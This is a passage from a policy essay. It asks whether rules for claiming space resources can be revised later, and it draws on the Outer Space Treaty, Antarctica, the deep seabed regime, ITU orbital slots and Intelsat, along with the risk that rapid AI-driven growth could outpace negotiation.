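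Distance brings back some of those costs. An offer and a reply between two stars 1,000 light-years apart take 2,000 years. Between the Milky Way and Andromeda they take five million years, so ten rounds of bargaining would take 50 million. Owners could avoid this delay by sending AI agents to bargain for them locally. But an agent in Andromeda would be working from instructions at least 2.5 million years old, and its owner would wait another 2.5 million years to hear what it had agreed to, by which time she might no longer want the deal.

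Owners would also have less to trade, because moving matter between galaxies takes so much energy. They would mostly exchange information, or promises about how each would use the resources it already had. If they traded promises, each would need someone trustworthy near the other to check that it kept its promise.

MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly imagine people bargaining before they settle space widely, while they are still close together and can trade claims to places nobody has reached. Trade could probably do most to correct a bad division of uses at this stage. People would know less about the galaxies and about what they would eventually want, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think this uncertainty could make them more willing to accept a fair way of deciding.

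Ordinary owners would also be most likely to sell too cheaply during this same period, and a waiting period on sales would protect them by blocking many of the deals that MacAskill and Moorhouse hope for. The law could still allow conditional swaps during the wait. For example, an owner could agree to trade her distant galaxies for another owner's Milky Way stars if, after a century of thought, she still cared only about the Milky Way. Neither owner would have to put a price on a galaxy now.

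## What earlier regimes for unowned resources show

There is no direct precedent for a waiting period on the sale of galaxies, but governments have made rules for other things that no country owned, such as the Moon, the deep seabed and the orbits used by television satellites. These rules give some evidence about whether early users keep what they take, and whether anyone can change the rules afterwards.

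### Space law in late 2026

The Outer Space Treaty came into force in 1967, and more than 110 states have joined it, including every major space power. Article I lets all states explore and use space freely, but requires them to do so for the benefit of all countries. Article II forbids "national appropriation" of space or any celestial body by claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. Planting a flag on the Moon therefore gives a country no right to the ground. Most lawyers think companies can't own the ground either. They reason that Article VI makes states responsible for what their companies do in space, and that a company's title would be worth little unless a state enforced it.

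The treaty doesn't settle whether someone may dig up part of the Moon and keep it. Hasin's *Developing a Global Order for Space Resources* (2021) notes that a legitimate mining business would need both a right to extract and secure ownership of what it extracted, and finds that scholars disagree about whether international law allows either. Supporters of mining often compare it to fishing, since nobody owns the high seas but a trawler's owner can sell the catch. Opponents reply that removing everything useful from a place is in effect taking the place, and that Article I obliges miners to share the benefits.

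The comparison with fishing gets weaker as the mining gets bigger. A company that owned whatever it extracted could take apart a small asteroid without claiming it, and the Dyson swarm builders Armstrong and Sandberg describe could do much the same to Mercury. Sunlight can be used without extracting anything, and under Article VIII people still own the objects they launch or build in space. The builders would therefore own the swarm's collectors and could use most of the Sun's output without claiming any territory. Other states could object under Article IX, which requires "due regard" for their interests, but the treaty sets no limit on how much sunlight one owner may use.

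In 2015, the US Congress passed a law that lets Americans own and sell any resources they recover from asteroids or other bodies, as long as they respect the country's international obligations. Congress added that the United States was not claiming sovereignty over any celestial body. Hasin observes that Congress interpreted the vague international rules rather than trying to change them. He thinks that if Americans start mining, the law could become the first real example of state practice on the subject. Customary international law grows out of what states do and what other states accept. If a few early miners sold their ore and few governments objected, the American reading could become the rule for everyone who came later, without anybody amending the treaty.

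At a 2025 UN meeting, some states argued that national mining laws are incompatible with Article II, while others defended them as legal and necessary for innovation, according to the American space-advocacy group NSS (2025).

The Artemis Accords, which the United States and seven other countries introduced in 2020, support the American reading. Signatories affirm that extracting resources doesn't inherently amount to national appropriation. The Accords aren't legally binding, but they have spread quickly. They had more than 75 signatories by 2026 (Dooren, *NASA Celebrates as Artemis Accords Surpasses 75 Signatories*, 2026). Vietnam later became the 78th, but China and Russia haven't signed.

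The Accords also provide for safety zones. A state working on the Moon can announce an area around its site and ask others to coordinate with it before doing anything there that might interfere with its work. The zone should be a reasonable size and end when the work ends, and signatories promise to respect everyone's free access. But the Accords don't limit how long the work may last, so a mine that ran for a century could have a safety zone the whole time.

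In 2016, the astronomer Martin Elvis and two colleagues described how someone could keep others off part of the Moon without mining or claiming it. A few peaks near the Moon's poles, covering only about one square kilometre in total, get almost constant sunlight. Someone could put a solar telescope on one of them and ask everyone else to stay away because visitors would disturb the observations. In practice, other countries would be unable to use the peak for as long as the telescope worked.

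### The Moon Agreement and the UN working group

The Moon Agreement of 1979 would have kept more of the Moon open. It describes the Moon's resources as the common heritage of mankind and requires its members to set up an international system for managing them once mining is about to become feasible, but it names nobody to decide when that point has been reached. Hasin reports that most states able to reach space rejected the agreement and that fewer than 20 states have joined. Saudi Arabia joined in 2012, signed the Artemis Accords in 2022 and left the Moon Agreement in 2024. The agreement also covers only the solar system, so MacAskill's proposed clause on extrasolar claims would fill a gap even if every country joined.

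A UN working group is trying to write principles for space resources that most countries can accept. *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, a page from the UN's space office, gives a five-year plan that ends with final principles in 2027. The whole UN space committee would have to agree to them by consensus, and the General Assembly might then adopt them as a resolution. They would probably not be legally binding.

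In July 2025, *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*, by the group's chair and vice-chair, Freeland and Ahmed, separated provisions with fairly general support from those without it. Most delegations accepted that miners must not appropriate territory. They hadn't agreed whether extraction itself counts as appropriation, whether states may declare safety zones, or whether to set rules for sharing the benefits. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) shows that the status of extraction was still unsettled in the October draft. In April 2026, Freeland promised delegates a consolidated draft by early September and said the group was aiming for consensus by 2027, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Outer Space*.

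Some of the wording in the July draft would matter much more if space industry became very large. One definition, still in brackets because delegates haven't agreed on it, would exclude solar energy from "space resources". The principles would then apply to the metal in a Dyson swarm but not to the more valuable light it collected. However, a provision with general support calls for miners to restore each site as far as practicable, and a disputed one calls for them not to destroy a celestial body, so following it would rule out dismantling Mercury.

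States could later revise the principles through the same committee, but it works by consensus, so one member could block any change. The Outer Space Treaty is formally easier to amend, because an amendment takes effect once a majority of the treaty's parties accept it. But the amendment binds only the states that accept it, so a country planning to claim an asteroid could refuse. That country could also leave the treaty with one year's notice. Many lawyers would say that the ban on appropriation has become customary law and would still bind the country, though nobody has tested this.

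### Antarctica: freezing the claims

By the 1950s, seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. In 1952, Argentines at Hope Bay fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party that was trying to land. The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims and didn't recognise anyone else's, but both reserved the right to make claims later.

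Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. Under Article IV, countries keep their existing claims but may not enlarge them or make new ones, and nothing a country does while the treaty is in force strengthens or weakens any claim. Building research stations therefore gains a country no territory, which removes one reason to race. The treaty also bans military bases, and each voting member may inspect any other country's station at any time.

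The Antarctic Treaty's freeze on territorial claims is close to what people who want to postpone space claims are asking for, and it has worked for more than 60 years. The seven claimants have kept their claims on paper, but can't use them to keep other members out. Early users have more of an advantage in voting. The original twelve members have permanent votes, while later members can vote only if they do substantial research in Antarctica, which is expensive. There are now 29 voting members and about as many without a vote.

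In 1988, the Antarctic Treaty's members finished a convention that would have allowed mining in Antarctica under strict controls. Australia and France decided not to ratify it, and it couldn't take effect without them. In 1991, the members instead adopted a protocol that bans mining.

From 2048, any voting member may call a conference to review this ban, but the ban doesn't expire then. To lift it, the conference would need a majority of all members, including three-quarters of the 26 states that had votes in 1991, and binding rules for mining would have to replace it. The change would then take effect only if all 26 ratified it. If each had a 90% chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would ratify is about 6%. A member could leave the protocol if a change adopted by the conference didn't take effect within three years, which gives the others some reason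 to compromise.

The veto that protects Antarctica would also protect a bad rule. If the treaty's members had agreed in 1959 to divide the continent among the seven claimants, and had required unanimity to change that, the seven would probably still own it.

Restraint has also been fairly easy in Antarctica, because most of its minerals lie under thick ice and nobody could mine them at a profit. Fishing around the continent does make money, and members have allowed it under a separate convention since the 1980s. China and Russia want to keep fishing there, and for years they have used the convention's consensus rule to block large new marine reserves, leaving those waters open.

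### The seabed: a revision that suited the strong

Potato-sized lumps of metal ore, called nodules, cover parts of the deep ocean floor. In 1970, the UN General Assembly declared the seabed beyond national limits to be the common heritage of mankind, and the Law of the Sea Convention of 1982 created the International Seabed Authority to manage it.

Under the convention, a company from a rich country that wants to explore the seabed must survey an area large enough for two mines and split it into two parts of equal estimated value. The Authority gives one part to the company and reserves the other for developing countries or for its own mining enterprise. The company doesn't know in advance which part it will get, so it has good reason to make the split fair. Governments could use the same method for asteroids, or even for galaxies, as long as a body like the Authority could check the survey.

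Governments and companies that had spent at least $30 million on deep-seabed mining by a set date could apply to become "pioneer investors", each with the exclusive right to explore up to 150,000 square kilometres of seabed. They had to give back half of this area over eight years. Most of those that remained received 15-year exploration contracts in 2001 and 2002, which the International Seabed Authority has since extended several times. These contracts don't allow commercial mining, but they give their holders priority over other applicants to mine the same sites.

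The 1982 rules also limited production and required miners to sell their technology to the Authority's enterprise. A conference was to review the whole system fifteen years after commercial mining began, and three-quarters of the member states could eventually impose changes on the rest. The United States refused to sign, and several other industrial countries stayed out. By late 1993, enough states had ratified the convention for it to take effect, but nearly all of them were developing countries that lacked the money and machines to mine the seabed.

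Negotiators rescued the system with a new agreement in 1994, which overrides the convention's mining rules wherever the two conflict. The agreement dropped the production limits and the compulsory technology transfer, and gave the main investors and consumers of the metals power to block decisions. It also guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's council if it joined. Germany, Britain and Japan then joined, but the United States still hasn't.

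The 1994 agreement shows that states can rewrite a common-heritage regime quickly when they want to. But they rewrote it to attract the countries that could mine, and those countries used their bargaining power to remove the review conference that could have imposed later changes on them. Under staged allocation, owners who benefited from the first round might likewise use their bargaining power to remove the second.

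More than 30 years later, commercial mining under the Authority still hasn't begun. A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026), a law firm briefing, reports that the Authority's council met in March without approving any mining or finishing its mining code. Members still disagree about how to share the benefits and who should pay for environmental damage. The Metals Company, whose subsidiaries hold exploration contracts from the Authority, has tried to get permission from the United States instead, where the Trump administration has made licences easier to get. The Authority is investigating whether its contractors have broken their obligations.

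The Authority could cancel the subsidiaries' contracts, and other countries could refuse the metal, but these penalties might not deter the parent company if American buyers would still buy the metal. The rules held while nobody had a profitable way to mine. The company now thinks it has one and is looking for a way around the rules.

### Orbital slots: first come, first served

A satellite about 35,800 kilometres above the equator takes one day to go round the Earth, so it appears to stay still in the sky and a fixed dish can point at it. The geostationary orbit is therefore useful for television and telephone links. One degree of the orbit is about 740 kilometres long, which leaves plenty of physical room, but satellites interfere with one another if they use the same frequencies too close together. If satellites had to be two degrees apart, there would be room for 180 of them on each frequency.

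The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, keeps the register. A government files a plan for a satellite, negotiates with the governments whose existing or planned satellites it might interfere with, and then has seven years from filing to start using the position. Later applicants must work around earlier ones. The government pays a processing fee but no rent for the orbit.

ITU members have resolved that registration gives no country permanent priority. But in practice an operator can replace an old satellite with a new one in the same position and keep its place in the register, so early users have been able to hold good positions for decades.

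The system also rewards claims on paper. Around 1990, the Pacific kingdom of Tonga filed for 16 positions although it had no satellites. After objections from Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, and others, it settled for six and offered to rent them out for about $2 million a year each. The ITU has since required more proof that applicants intend to launch. But in 2021, Rwanda filed for more than 300,000 satellites in lower orbits, over 60 times as many as were then working.

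In the Bogotá Declaration of 1976, eight equatorial countries, including Colombia, Indonesia and Kenya, claimed the parts of the geostationary orbit directly above their territory. They argued that the orbit exists because of the Earth's gravity and is therefore a natural resource of the countries below it. They added that the Outer Space Treaty doesn't define where space begins, so its ban on appropriation needn't apply. The countries with satellites rejected these claims, and the eight had no way to remove the satellites above them.

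The claim failed, but developing countries kept asking for guaranteed access and got some. In 1977, an ITU conference assigned orbital positions and channels for satellite television to individual countries in most of the world, whether or not they had satellites. By 1988, ITU members had also agreed to reserve at least one position for every country in certain frequency bands used for other communications. Under this modest form of staged allocation, early users kept the positions and frequencies they were using, and latecomers got a reserve in less crowded bands.

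The ITU can make such changes partly because its members hold a conference every few years to revise the radio rules, and partly because they need one another's cooperation. A country that ignored the register would interfere with others' signals, and they could just as easily interfere with its own.

Some of these rules already extend to the Moon. IT-Online's *ITU sets sights on the Moon* (2026) reports that ITU members adopted their first resolution on lunar exploration at this level in November 2026. Ten countries have filed for frequencies on or around the Moon, and the 2027 radio conference will consider how to allocate them. China, Russia and Brazil submitted the resolution together, according to *ITU adopts first-ever resolution on spectrum use for lunar exploration* (2026) in China's state-run Global Times. The ITU's members include China, Russia and most of the countries that have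 signed the Artemis Accords, so rivals can evidently still agree about the Moon when interference would hurt them all. It helps that most of the 194 members have no lunar filings to defend yet.

### Intelsat: an interim agreement that ended

In 1964, the United States was far ahead in communications satellites. It wanted one global network, while the Europeans feared that any permanent agreement would lock in the American lead. The two sides compromised by setting up Intelsat under an interim agreement and promising to negotiate a permanent one later.

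The interim terms suited the United States. Members voted in proportion to their investment, and Comsat, the company that represented the United States, started with 61%. New members could together take at most 17% of the total, which would shrink existing members' shares proportionally, so Comsat could never fall below 50.6% (61% × 83%). Comsat also managed the network. The other members' main protection was that important decisions needed at least 12.5 percentage points of votes besides Comsat's.

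The permanent agreement took effect in 1973, although the members had hoped to have it in force by 1970. It tied each member's investment to its use of the network and capped any member's share of the votes on the governing board at 40%. In an assembly of governments, every country had one vote on some questions. Comsat lost its control over management after a six-year transition, and its share had fallen to about a quarter by the 1980s.

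MacAskill cites Intelsat as a success for temporary rules, and it is the best example in this section of a dominant country giving up power on a schedule. The old rules stayed in force until the members agreed on new ones, so the United States could have kept its majority by refusing to compromise. But it had reasons to compromise. American satellites were worth little without foreign partners, because an international call needs a ground station at each end. Europe and Japan were also learning to build satellites, and the Soviet Union was setting up a rival network.

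In return, the United States got a rule that helped protect the network Comsat had built. Members that wanted to set up separate international systems had to consult Intelsat first, to avoid doing it significant economic harm. In 2001, Intelsat's member governments turned the cooperative into a private company, which took over the satellites and the use of most of their orbital positions. SES, a satellite operator based in Luxembourg, bought that company in 2025.

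### The four cases compared

| Regime | First rule | Route of revision | What early users kept | What made revision possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Antarctica | No new claims, and old ones frozen | Unanimity among voting members, with a special procedure for mining after 2048 | Claims on paper, permanent votes and a veto over mining | Nobody was making money from mining |
| Deep seabed | Common heritage under one authority | A new agreement that overrode the old rules | Priority at the sites they had explored | The system needed rich countries, which refused to join without changes |
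| Orbital slots | Earlier filings have priority | A conference of all members every few years | Positions where they can replace old satellites | Everyone suffers from interference, and the reserve took nothing from existing users |
| Intelsat | American majority for an interim period | A promise to renegotiate | Some protection from rivals, and management for six more years | The United States needed foreign ground stations |

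Early users kept something in every case, though usually much less than full ownership. The age of a rule seems to have mattered less than which countries needed the others' cooperation. Developing countries had a large majority in the seabed negotiations but gave way to the few countries that could mine. The United States gave up its majority of the votes in Intelsat. These are only four cases, all negotiated by governments during or just after the Cold War, so they may be a poor guide to other circumstances.

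### Cheap restraint and the power to retaliate

All four regimes began when the resource was expensive to use. Antarctic ore and seabed nodules weren't worth mining, and only a few governments could launch a satellite. States therefore gave up little by signing, and they had years to negotiate before anyone could take much.

The price of launching things into space fell by more than a factor of ten over a couple of decades, to $1,500 per kilogram in 2021, according to *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026*. SpaceX hopes its Starship rocket will make launches another 10 to 100 times cheaper, though several test launches failed in 2025. Launching 1,000 tonnes of mining machinery would cost $1.5 billion at the 2021 price and $15 million at a hundredth of that price. Self-copying factories would require launching far less machinery. AI that could run such factories might make asteroids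 profitable to mine within a few years, before governments had agreed on any rules for them.

The UN working group began in 2021 and hopes to finish its non-binding principles in 2027. If the space economy doubled every six months, it would grow about 4,000-fold in those six years. The seabed revision took twelve years, long enough for an industry doubling at that rate to grow 17-million-fold. AI could help diplomats draft and compare texts much faster, but governments would still have to decide what they were willing to give up.

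In each regime, several parties could also hurt anyone who broke the rules. In 1959, the United States and the Soviet Union could both have put bases all over Antarctica. Satellite operators can jam one another, and even a company that mines the seabed without the Authority's permission needs customers, ports and insurers. Hasin expects space law to develop gradually, as the law of the sea did, with pioneers acting first and coordination, allocation and regulation following in stages. He thinks a comprehensive regime is unlikely until its supporters have enough leverage to change the minds of spacefaring states.

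That sequence assumes that other states will still have some leverage in the later stages. If a country or company with advanced AI outgrew everyone else while it was still a pioneer, it could leave the Outer Space Treaty, ignore its rivals' protests and defend whatever it had taken. The later stages would then depend on its goodwill. Outside the solar system, inspections like those in Antarctica would also require inspectors to travel with the probes.

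Intelsat suggests that countries can keep some leverage over the leader by making sure it still needs something from them. No country can currently make the most advanced AI chips alone, since the machines that print them come from the Netherlands and most of the factories are in Taiwan. Governments could use this dependence to get a binding agreement on space before anyone has a decisive lead. But robots that build factories could also build chip factories, so the dependence might end around the time the first large claims become possible.
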